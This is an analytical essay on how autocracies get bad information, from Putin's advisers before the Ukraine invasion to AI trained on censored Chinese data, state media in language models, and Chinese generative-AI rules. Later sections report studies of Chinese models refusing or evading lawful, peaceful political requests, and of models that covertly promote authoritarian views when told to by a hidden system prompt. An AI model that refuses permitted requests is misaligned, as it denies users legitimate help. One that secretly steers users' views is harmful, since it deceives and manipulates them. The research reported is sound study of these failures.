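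The American government was right that Putin would attack Ukraine. About three months before the invasion, CIA director William Burns and the American ambassador in Moscow told Nikolai Patrushev, an adviser close to Putin, that they knew of the plans. According to a Foreign Affairs article reposted by Geopolitic.ro (2023), Patrushev said nothing about the invasion. Burns took his look to mean that the Russian military could achieve what it wanted.

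Many independent analysts thought an invasion unlikely. According to War on the Rocks, Reuters interviewed over a dozen people, including Western intelligence officials and Russians familiar with Kremlin thinking, and nearly all considered an imminent invasion unlikely. Others argued that a war would be so damaging to both sides that Putin must be bluffing. That argument holds only if Putin could foresee the damage too.

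American intelligence officials wrongly told the White House to expect a quick Russian victory, according to The Intercept's *Why Did They Get It So Wrong?* (2022). *Armies and Autocrats*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, says most experts predicted the same. Nine days before the invasion, Watling and Reynolds wrote that most assessments predicted that Russian forces would envelop Kyiv within days of an all-out assault.

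This was a reasonable inference from what analysts could count. Russia had about 317 combat aircraft within range. Ukraine had about 105, some unfit for combat, and was short of munitions for them. Many of Ukraine's best troops were tied down in the east, where air attacks would make it hard to move them. Watling and Reynolds expected Russian armour and artillery to overrun Ukraine's positions quickly.

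Corruption and bad leadership are harder to measure. The Intercept suggests that high-tech surveillance may have blinded the United States to how much corruption had weakened the Russian army. *Armies and Autocrats* adds that Russia had fought only weak opponents in Georgia, Crimea and Syria, so its successes there showed nothing about how it would perform against a determined one.

After the invasion began, RUSI described Ukrainians' faith in their army as "worryingly divergent" from the view of professional military analysts, and wrote that the war was shattering Ukrainians' expectations. Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv about five weeks later. The 51% who trusted the army to repel an invasion had predicted the outcome better than the professionals, at least around the capital, though some of them may have answered out of patriotism.

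Analysts in London and Washington also overrated Russia's army, so Putin didn't need flatterers to make him overconfident about the first week. But Watling and Reynolds wrote that Ukrainians would fight if Russia invaded, and they called the attempt to subdue the country a major gamble. An honest foreign adviser who shared their views would have told Putin that he could reach Kyiv within days but might then face a long insurgency. That advice would have been wrong about the battle but a valuable warning about the occupation. Putin's apparent belief that Ukrainians would put up with occupation most needs an explanation other than the error he shared with foreign analysts.

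### Flattery, secrecy and shared beliefs

The usual explanation is that subordinates told Putin what he wanted to hear. The economist Georgy Egorov says in Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that decision-making "collapsed to just a few people close to Putin who acted like yes-men". Riehle likewise accuses the FSB's analysts of pandering to leaders who were determined to punish Ukraine. Putin had made it easy to know what would please him. An analyst who knew his superior's opinion could benefit by moving his own estimate towards it, as in Prendergast's model of yes men.

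Putin may also have wanted little advice. RUSI's *No War for Old Spies* includes among the standard explanations that autocrats often act as their own intelligence officers and ignore the truth even when told it. Putin, a former KGB officer who had published his own account of Ukraine's history, may have considered himself the expert, as Saddam did about America. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* cites research which found that before the invasion he ignored public and private advice from military and foreign affairs experts unless it fully supported his decision. If this is right, some experts did warn him, and he might have ignored a more honest intelligence service too.

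Secrecy kept other people from raising useful objections. According to Geopolitic.ro, Putin hid his intentions from his own troops even though he knew the Americans had discovered the plan. A regimental commander who thinks he is on an exercise has no reason to report that he lacks the fuel for a war.

The secrecy was not complete, however. Airborne commanders took part in the December wargames, and Dmitry Kozak, the Kremlin's deputy chief of staff, had by then spent about a year chairing a committee that coordinated the services' work against Ukraine. Secrecy helps to explain why Russian units were badly prepared, but it explains little about the political forecast, because the Ninth Directorate knew what it was planning for.

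The services may have believed their own optimism. Soldatov and Borogan argue that Russian security officers sincerely believe their conspiracy theories. Many think foreign enemies, rather than internal problems, brought down the Soviet Union. The FSB trains its people to look for hidden motives, and they tend to assume that Western money is behind popular movements.

An officer who thinks the West organised Ukraine's 2014 revolution may expect resistance to stop once its organisers are gone. He will see Kyiv's volunteer groups as a network to dismantle. According to RUSI, Russian special forces under FSB direction intended to target such groups ruthlessly. The directorate could therefore have used the survey result about Kyiv to choose targets, when it should have taken it as a warning.

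Putin, like Patrushev, Bortnikov and Naryshkin, joined the KGB in the 1970s, and *No War for Old Spies* attributes much of Russia's failure to ideas about intelligence that the four men formed there. When a ruler and his analysts start from the same assumptions, their reports can agree with him without anyone distorting them.

Some of the Kremlin's optimism also had a basis in events. According to a RUSI study summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Russia had a secret plan to wipe Ukraine off the face of the Earth* (2022), Ukraine's allies did too little to deter Russia, which made the Kremlin confident that it could invade without much interference from abroad.

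Shared belief seems the best supported of these explanations, because the FSB assigned 200 officers to an occupation that made sense only if most Ukrainians would tolerate it. This evidence isn't decisive, because officers who privately expected an uprising would probably have obeyed the same orders. Flattery is also very plausible, but most of the public evidence for it is second-hand. Only comparing the Fifth Service's internal drafts with the reports it sent to Putin could show how much the analysts changed to please him.

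### Why a ruler might prefer worse advisers

Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's model of repression and loyalty shows how a ruler comes to have poor advisers. The ruler does not know whether he is currently vulnerable to an opponent. He can take costly precautions, and he loses power only if he is vulnerable and has taken none. To find out whether he is vulnerable, he appoints an adviser, and he can choose how able that adviser is.

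An able adviser can use what he discovers against the ruler. If he sees that the ruler is vulnerable and expects to do well under the opposition, he can report that all is well and wait for the ruler to fall. A mediocre adviser stays loyal because he is less sure of his findings, and if he lies and the ruler survives, the ruler will learn what he really knew and withhold his reward.

An opponent who overthrows a ruler with a record of repression has more reason to kill him, because he would be dangerous if he returned. So the more a ruler represses, the more he needs to avoid betrayal.

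An example, again with made-up numbers, shows how this affects his choice of adviser. The ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, and taking precautions loses him 10 points. An able adviser always knows whether he is vulnerable, but three in ten able advisers would betray him. A mediocre adviser never betrays him but is wrong 20% of the time.

| | Able adviser | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler receives wrong advice | 6% | 20% |
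| Ruler takes precautions | 14% | 32% |
| Ruler loses power | 6% | 4% |
| Expected cost if losing power costs 50 points | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Expected cost if losing power costs 120 points | 8.6 | 8.0 |

A ruler who could retire in peace, and would lose 50 points if he lost power, does better with the able adviser, while one who expects his successor to kill him, and would lose 120, does better with the mediocre one. The second ruler gets wrong advice more than three times as often in return for a smaller chance of losing power, and both rulers are choosing rationally.

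Egorov and Sonin say that their model is not a theory of war. It applies to Ukraine because a ruler who has picked his advisers for loyalty has to rely on the same people when he considers an invasion, even if none of them is thinking of betraying him. The mediocre adviser in the model, unlike a yes-man, honestly reports what he believes, but he is often mistaken. The model therefore fits Egorov's remark about yes-men less well than it fits the explanation that the services believed their own optimism.

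Putin's career offers some support. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* notes that he has relied more and more on old personal connections and given high posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. Egorov considers Putin's economic policies relatively sound in his first term, when Putin resisted calls to squander Russia's oil income.

But some of the men around Putin in 2022 had been there since before he became president. Patrushev, for example, succeeded him as head of the FSB in 1999. Replacing able people with loyal ones can't explain why the same adviser would have served him adequately in 2002 and badly in 2022. Patrushev may have changed, Putin may have stopped listening, or other people who used to correct them both may have gone.

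The decline is not inevitable. Egorov argues that China avoided it for a time because its previous three presidents each ruled for only about a decade. In Spain, Francisco Franco appointed competent reformers late in his rule, but only after repression had fallen sharply, as the theory predicts.

### After the invasion

In the first months of the war, Soldatov and others reported that Putin had put Beseda under house arrest for the early failures. American officials later told the Washington Post that they had seen no evidence of Putin holding any official to account. When RFE/RL asked Soldatov about this, he said the FSB and the Kremlin wanted people to believe that no one had been held to account, because officially everything was going according to plan.

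The two accounts could be reconciled if the arrest was short and secret enough to escape the Americans' notice. Any disgrace was temporary, however. In March 2025 the Kremlin sent Beseda, by then an adviser to the head of the FSB, to Riyadh for talks with the American government. Officers who watched his career had little reason to think that a wrong but welcome forecast would ruin them.

There is less evidence about what Putin heard after the fighting started. The National Interest's *Is Putin’s Machiavellian Repression Backfiring in Ukraine?* quotes a former senior American intelligence official who suspected that Putin was getting incomplete or inaccurate information. This might explain why Russia kept repeating failed attacks. The official called this a theory, and generals can also repeat a bad attack because their troops are not trained for a better one.

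The war also reduced what the services could find out. European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers who had worked under diplomatic cover, and Riehle thinks the expulsions, along with many arrests, have probably cut Russia's access to strategic intelligence significantly. The services shifted much of their effort to battlefield targets and the supply routes for Western weapons to Ukraine. Even a candid service would now have less to tell Putin about what European governments intend.

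Riehle also describes the services as resilient and able to learn from mistakes. Soldatov expected the many officers with experience of Ukraine to change how their colleagues thought. These officers may well understand better how Ukrainians fight, but they still have to report through their superiors. Egorov and Sonin write in the March 2026 version of their paper that the war has badly damaged Putin's regime. If the war has also made losing power worse for him, their model predicts that he will care even more about his advisers' loyalty and less about their competence.

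## AI trained on censored and falsified data in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong, China's leader, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country and merge its farms into huge communes. Local officials knew that he expected record harvests, so they inflated their figures. The government took grain based on these figures, which left many villages with too little to eat, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* cites the campaign as a leader's miscalculation that better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop, although subordinates had also supplied many of the false figures.

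Suppose a planning ministry had trained an AI system on those reports to predict harvests from rainfall, soil and acreage. The system would learn only from the harvests officials reported. For illustration, if every village harvested about 100 tonnes and every official added 50, the system would learn to predict about 150. Developers normally test a system on data held back from training, but here those data would be more of the same reports. The system would therefore appear highly accurate while overstating the real harvest by half.

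Collecting more reports would not remove the exaggeration. If honest mistakes also scatter the reports by about 20 tonnes in either direction, averaging 100 of them cuts that error to about 2 tonnes, and averaging 10,000 cuts it to 0.2. But the 50 tonnes that every official adds will stay in the average. If independent inspectors weighed a few hundred harvests, the system could learn how much officials exaggerate and correct for it, but a ruler with honest inspectors would need the system less.

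### Why machine learning could mislead an autocrat

In 2022, Farrell and colleagues made this problem part of a general argument. They treat every government as a feedback system that adopts a policy and then has to find out whether it worked. In a democracy, voters, opposition parties and journalists supply much of that information, though not always accurately. An autocrat who silences them has to rely on officials, petitions and secret opinion surveys.

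By 2022 there was good evidence that autocracies lack honest feedback. Chinese officials could win promotion if their regions grew quickly, and they often manipulated the growth figures. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online disease-reporting system that could alert Beijing early, but it depended on local officials to use it. When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, the local authorities punished a doctor who had reported it and kept announcing "no new cases" until important political meetings were over.

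Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, seems to offer rulers a way to bypass those officials and read the public mood from what millions of people write online. The historian Yuval Harari had argued that concentrating information in one place, which handicapped autocracies in the twentieth century, might become their decisive advantage. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, recalls that he helped write the 2022 essay because he thought Harari was wrong. Rulers were nonetheless attracted to the technology. China's leader, Xi Jinping, presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data and AI, but later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city flats to improve the statistics.

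The essay also argues that the programs will learn from data that fear and ambition have already distorted. Much of its evidence came from democracies. Amazon, for example, trained a recruiting program on human recruiters' decisions, and the program discriminated against women. But there was some direct evidence from China too. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored and which China regularly blocks. The two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and historical events. A program built on Baidu Baike would therefore start with different political associations from one built on Wikipedia,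 even without political instructions.

The claim that the distortion will stay hidden from the ruler and grow had the weakest support. If the police use past arrests to decide whom to watch, they will arrest more people from the groups they already suspected, and the new arrests will seem to prove the system right. In a democracy those people can protest or go to court, but in an autocracy the ruler may never hear that anything is wrong. This is plausible, but it was mostly extrapolated from biased systems in democracies. Farrell himself later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and welcomed a study by Eddie Yang that tested a similar argument with data.

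### Yang's censorship experiment

Yang, a political scientist, studied AI that censors social media. People who fear punishment avoid dangerous subjects or write about them in coded language, so the AI's training data lack open criticism. This is a different problem from data that contain false information, such as a false harvest figure.

Suppose two censorship programs are each trained on a million posts, the first from a mild regime and the second from a harsh one. The first program's data includes 10,000 openly critical posts, with many kinds of complaint. The second's includes only 100, most of them about the same few subjects. If a crisis then makes people in the harsh regime angry enough to write what they think, the second program will encounter criticism unlike anything in its training data.

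The experiment used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. According to Farrell, Yang scored them with a model that an unnamed Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. This let him approximate the tools that censors use.

In the latest version of *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, from 2025, Yang reports that the AI's censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. The 2023 abstract posted on Marginal Revolution attributes the larger drop in a crisis to people revealing their true preferences. Both abstracts give the direction of the effect but not its size, which leaves open whether censors would find the loss of accuracy a nuisance or a serious danger.

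Yang also tested whether more data would solve the problem. Farrell describes the gains from adding more censored posts as negligible, but adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-speaking Twitter users improved accuracy significantly, because they contained language that people in China avoid. Posts written in free countries can therefore help an autocracy censor its own citizens.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) is less convinced that foreign data help. People in China use puns and coded phrases that often do not appear abroad, and he says academic simulations found that imported data did not make up for the bias. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who takes hope from the weaknesses of censorship, so he has some reason to emphasise them. But his account is compatible with Yang's results if foreign data repair only part of the damage. He advises Chinese people on Western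 platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect examples of coded language from their posts.

Chinese censors still work quickly once they know what to look for. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law writes that discussion of the remarks jumped on Chinese platforms before officials suppressed it. One user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a private joke about immortality, but it never arrived. Software has more trouble recognising new forms of dissent, such as the blank sheets of paper that people held up in 2022 to protest against Covid restrictions, so human reviewers still judge the ambiguous cases. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) also found a notable gap between human and automated censorship decisions in China. They argue that the automated system's main strength is profiling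 users and sorting information on a large scale.

Yang measured how well software picks out posts to censor. A censor has to judge each post, but a ruler who wants to know what the public thinks may need only a rough total. If he knows that the program finds 40% of critical posts and it flags 4,000, he can work out that there are about 10,000. But if Yang is right that accuracy falls most in a crisis, this estimate will be least reliable when he most needs it. Suppose that in a crisis the number of critical posts rises to 40,000 and the program finds only 20% of them. It flags 8,000, and the ruler, still assuming 40%, concludes that criticism has doubled to 20,000 posts when it has actually quadrupled.

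### False alarms, missed threats and doctored figures

A regime that uses AI to look for likely opponents also has to decide how suspicious a person must seem before the police act. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, some of whom will turn against the regime as a result, while a higher one misses more of the people organising against it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this trade-off the autocrat's *calibration dilemma* in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

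The trade-off is severe because serious opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a population of a million with ten real threats, and a system that is 99% accurate. The first row below shows their example, and the other rows use invented figures for higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Threats found | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (finds 99% of threats, wrongly flags 1% of others) | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 10,000 |
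| Medium (finds 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 8 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| High (finds 50%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 5 | 5 | about 100 |

Even at the high threshold, about 95% of the people flagged are innocent. The KGB's search for signs of nuclear attack had a similar weakness, because it tried to detect a very rare event from signs that are common in peacetime.

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A system that found nine of the ten threats and wrongly flagged one person in a million would raise only one false alarm. Their better argument is that such accuracy would not last, because people change their behavior once they learn what gets them flagged. They leave their phones at home or invent new slang, while the system is still checking for the old signs.

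Officials also manipulate the figures. Local officials have a reason to suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and to inflate them when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software may also overstate its reliability. This is an old reporting failure, but it may now be harder to notice because a computed risk score looks more objective than an official's letter.

China's health code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic, was open to this kind of abuse. A red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who read those codes as medical data would have mistaken a protest by bank customers for an infection risk. Since March 2022, China has required large platforms to register details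 of their recommendation algorithms and report changes to them. But knowing how a system is set up does not let a regulator tell whether local officials have entered false data.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma produces "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until people rebel and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is the end of China's strict Covid policy in December 2022, weeks after protests in many cities. The example fits only loosely, because the policy was meant to control infection more than dissent, and economic strain also pushed Beijing to reopen. Still, the leadership may have learned more about the public's patience from those protests than from nearly three years of health data.

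AI does help autocrats with some tasks. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it can identify known individuals in controlled settings and filter predictable content. ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control* describes research, led by an MIT professor, that found facial recognition was curbing protest in China. This is compatible with Yang, because fear changes what people write but not their faces, so photographs are better training data than social media posts. People can still hide from a camera, as protesters in Hong Kong did with masks, umbrellas and laser pointers.

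### State media in the training data

The distortion also reaches AI built outside China. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe how data from democracies help autocracies repress, while censorship and propaganda influence AI built in democracies. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. A company that wants its system to write good Chinese therefore has to train it on a lot of text from an internet the Chinese government controls.

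In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced some of this text into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's political thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set.

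Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. That is about 41 times as many as came from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would not remove most of this material.

Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They took 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media and prompted models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic with the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the ordinary Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included state media.

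To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an *open-weight model*, meaning that its parameters are published and others can alter them. They trained one version on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news with similar subjects and dates, and a third on general Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

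This is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled which text they added. However, Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have changed it more than they would change a model trained on a lot of it. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

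They therefore put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, both shown in the same language, without being told which answer came from the Chinese question. For questions about China, they judged that answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. Questions that real users had asked produced the same pattern. These models are American, so the effect does not depend on the refusals that developers build into Chinese ones.

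Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from the others in many other ways.

The percentages in these comparisons show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A more favourable answer is also not necessarily less accurate. English text has its own slant, and Yang notes that AI trained mainly on English sources tends to reflect popular opinion in Western democracies.

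The original tests date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the study, has since tested newer models and reports that they complete the memorised phrases at substantially higher rates. Waight and Yang say in *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that the findings have held up in their replications.

An official in Beijing who asks an American chatbot for an outside opinion on Chinese policy may therefore get back some of his own government's propaganda. He can reduce the risk by asking in English too and comparing the answers. But Waight and colleagues warn that companies could eliminate the difference between languages, for instance by translating questions behind the scenes, without removing state media's influence.

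### Military and diplomatic analysis

Almost all of this research concerns domestic politics, where a regime censors and watches its own citizens. None of the studies tested AI on the questions a ruler faces before a war, so any conclusions about military analysis are inferences.

Some of the evidence a ruler needs is affected much less by his subjects' fear. His officials' fear does not change satellite photographs of foreign ports, world oil prices or foreign newspapers. An AI system that worked from these sources could avoid much of the self-censorship that Yang describes, but an enemy could still deceive it. In 1941, even a perfect count of the German divisions in Poland would not have refuted Hitler's story that they were there to stay out of range of British bombers.

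Photographs can also mislead about an army's quality. Saddam Hussein's staff lined up seventy freshly painted vehicles for inspection, though none of them would start. A program that counted vehicles from above would have counted all seventy. A long series of photographs might have exposed the deception by showing that the vehicles never moved.

People still have to decide what the photographs mean. Somebody has to label past examples to train a system to distinguish a military exercise from preparations for an attack, and that person may know which label his superiors prefer. Farrell and colleagues argue that a leader's ideology will influence both the goals officials set for such systems and how they interpret the results. Their argument applies to foreign data as much as domestic.

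The data on a ruler's own forces are probably the worst. Reports on fuel, spare parts and training come from officers whose careers depend on them, just as the harvest reports came from officials who wanted to please Mao. An AI system trained on those reports would tend to repeat their exaggerations. It might do better with readings from vehicle sensors, if commanders could not tamper with them. A regime could therefore have excellent estimates of a foreign army and poor ones of its own, and attack because the comparison looked favourable.

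Diplomatic analysis relies more on text, and the Nature study offers some direct evidence on this kind of work. Waight and colleagues also asked the commercial models about foreign governments. For Russia and North Korea, the answers to questions in Chinese were the more favourable ones between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time. The answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. An analyst in Beijing could therefore get an accurate count of Russian tanks from satellite photographs, then ask a chatbot in Chinese about the Russian government and get an overly favourable answer.

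## Language models under political control

Chinese state media probably entered American language models because their developers needed Chinese text. Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A government has far more power over developers in its own country, since it can order them to change their models' answers and shut down their services if they refuse.

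It can intervene at four points. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why people in Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper in 2022. If the developer removed every account of the protests from the training data, the model will have little information about them and may make something up. The developer can instead leave the data alone and use *fine-tuning*, further training that changes how a finished model behaves. People write or select acceptable answers, such as an apology or the official explanation, and the model learns to produce them even when it could say more.

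The company that runs the chatbot can then add a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions to the model that the user usually does not see. The company might use it to instruct the model to describe the protests as small and isolated. Finally, a filter can block the question or the finished answer, so the model may write an accurate account that the user never reads.

Filters and system prompts leave the model unchanged, and an operator can remove them quickly. Fine-tuning alters the model's parameters and takes more work to reverse. Missing training data is even harder to fix, because somebody has to find the missing text.

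### The Chinese rules

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, harmony and patriotism. The article prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also requires steps to make the output more accurate. An accurate answer about the Great Leap Forward could harm the nation's image, and the Measures do not specify which duty comes first.

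Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, 611 AI services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025. The regulator also checks services after their release. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote its report on a 2025 campaign, during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content.

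A Chinese national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, describes how to test generative AI services. The standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks, eight of which concern socialist values. The others include discrimination, copyright violations and breaches of privacy.

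Before collecting from a data source, a company must examine a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. It would therefore reject a foreign news site with forbidden content on 6 of every 100 pages, even though the other 94 are permitted. The company filters the data it keeps. It can then fine-tune the model using questions that tend to produce forbidden answers. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week.

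The finished model has to answer questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The subjects it should not refuse include China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore can't comply by making its model refuse everything political, because the model has to give acceptable answers about China's political system.

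Several companies subject to the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to a note to the English translation, the authorities may not be able to fully enforce the standard's stricter parts because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

### Refusals, omissions and false statements

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and others in 2025. They chose subjects from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from blocked pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

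When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even excluding refusals.

Some of the answers plainly left out the main point, though a short answer isn't necessarily a censored one. One Chinese model's answer to a question about internet censorship in China didn't include the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The answer was that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and creates a clean space for the people.

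Other answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another disputed a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replying that there was no official information that he was one. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. The rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8%, within the American range. Some of the errors may also have been ordinary mistakes by models trained on little text about the subject, so the evidence for deliberate falsehood is weaker than the evidence for refusal.

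A refusal does the least damage to someone who depends on a model's answers. Suppose a ruler's staff ask a model 100 questions, and the honest answer to 30 of them is unwelcome. If the model refuses those 30, the staff know what to investigate by other means. If it answers all 100 but leaves the unwelcome fact out of 30, the staff would have to check every answer to find those 30. The rule against refusing questions about China's system pushes developers towards leaving facts out.

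Pan and Xu could not compare the same model with and without the rules, so they are cautious about what caused the difference. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that the language of the training data explains only part of that gap. The version of ChatGLM they tested predates the Measures and refused far less than the other Chinese models. But ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may explain equally well why it refused less.

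Some refusals served no obvious political purpose. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

### Which requests Chinese models refuse

A high refusal rate may only mean that a model is cautious about everything. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing one feature of a request at a time. They wrote 72 political requests that an ordinary citizen might make, all for help with lawful and peaceful activities. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which were identical except for the city names and the word for the government.

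In English, the four main Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86% of requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused for Chinese cities and pointed the user towards official channels. American models also refused more requests about China (23%, compared with almost none elsewhere), so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause of the pattern.

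Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organise others, and whether he supported or opposed the government.

| Request to a Chinese model | Refused |
|---|---|
| Express support for the government | 24% |
| Express criticism of the government | 42% |
| Organise people in support of the government | 54% |
| Organise people against the government | 66% |

The models refused requests to help organise the government's supporters more often than requests to help criticise the government. Researchers have found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often leave criticism alone but delete posts that could lead people to act together. A ruler has a reason to allow criticism, because it shows him corruption and failed policies that his officials would rather hide.

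However, the models still refused 42% of the requests for plain criticism, and not because they mistook it for organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests, three of the four recognised about 95% of the time that such criticism did not involve organising. Doubao refused about one in seven of the classification tasks, and only where the request involved political organising in China. If an analyst in a security ministry used Doubao to sort complaints by how dangerous they were, it would refuse to classify some of the complaints he most wanted to find.

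Developers may be overcautious because the regulator can punish them for an answer that goes too far but has less reason to punish one that is too cautious. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of control blocks more than the state's own censors do and gives the ruler less information. They can't show that caution about regulation causes the refusals, because training data or ordinary safety training might produce the same ones.

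When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models evaded 23% of political requests, compared with 2% in English. They sent the user to official channels or gave a little help with heavy qualifications. Because these answers were not open refusals, counting only refusals would make the models seem less restricted in Chinese than they were.

The same study shows how unreliable broad comparisons between countries can be. The gap between refusal rates for harmful political requests and for other harmful requests seemed to be about 18 percentage points larger for Chinese models than for American ones. But the comparison included only eight models, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models.

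### An instruction the user does not see

A state, or anyone else who operates a chatbot, can also change its answers with a few sentences of instructions. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models a system prompt that told them to secretly promote authoritarian views. The models came from China, Europe, Russia and the United States, although four were successive training stages of one American model.

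The researchers first measured each model's ordinary behaviour. They used 15 questionnaires that psychologists developed to measure authoritarian attitudes in people, a set of invented situations in which the model had to choose what to do, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks, such as a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. They defined authoritarianism as deference to authority, support for harming people whom authority condemns, and strong attachment to traditional norms.

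Without the system prompt, every model agreed with a fair number of authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but few expressed such views in the writing tasks, where no finished model exceeded 8%. With the prompt, 15 of the 17 became more authoritarian, and the increase in the writing tasks was very large. Claude Haiku 4.5, an American model, refused to cooperate. YandexGPT 5, a Russian model, answered much as before. Einwiller and colleagues could not explain why YandexGPT changed so little, but it may be bad at following instructions.

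Country of origin did not predict how authoritarian a model was, and Grok from the United States, EuroLLM from Europe and GigaChat from Russia all stood out. This is fairly weak evidence that origin doesn't matter, because the sample included only two Chinese models and the researchers asked everything in English. They also cite a study by Maarten Buyl and others that found the opposite. The result does not contradict Pan and Xu, because a model can reject a general statement about obeying authority but still refuse to discuss Liu Xiaobo.

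Some of the individual scores are also rough. When models answered the questionnaires in their own words, other AI models judged the answers, and these judges found only 38% of the authoritarian ones while wrongly flagging 3% of the rest. Einwiller and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

true share = (flagged share − 3%) / (38% − 3%).

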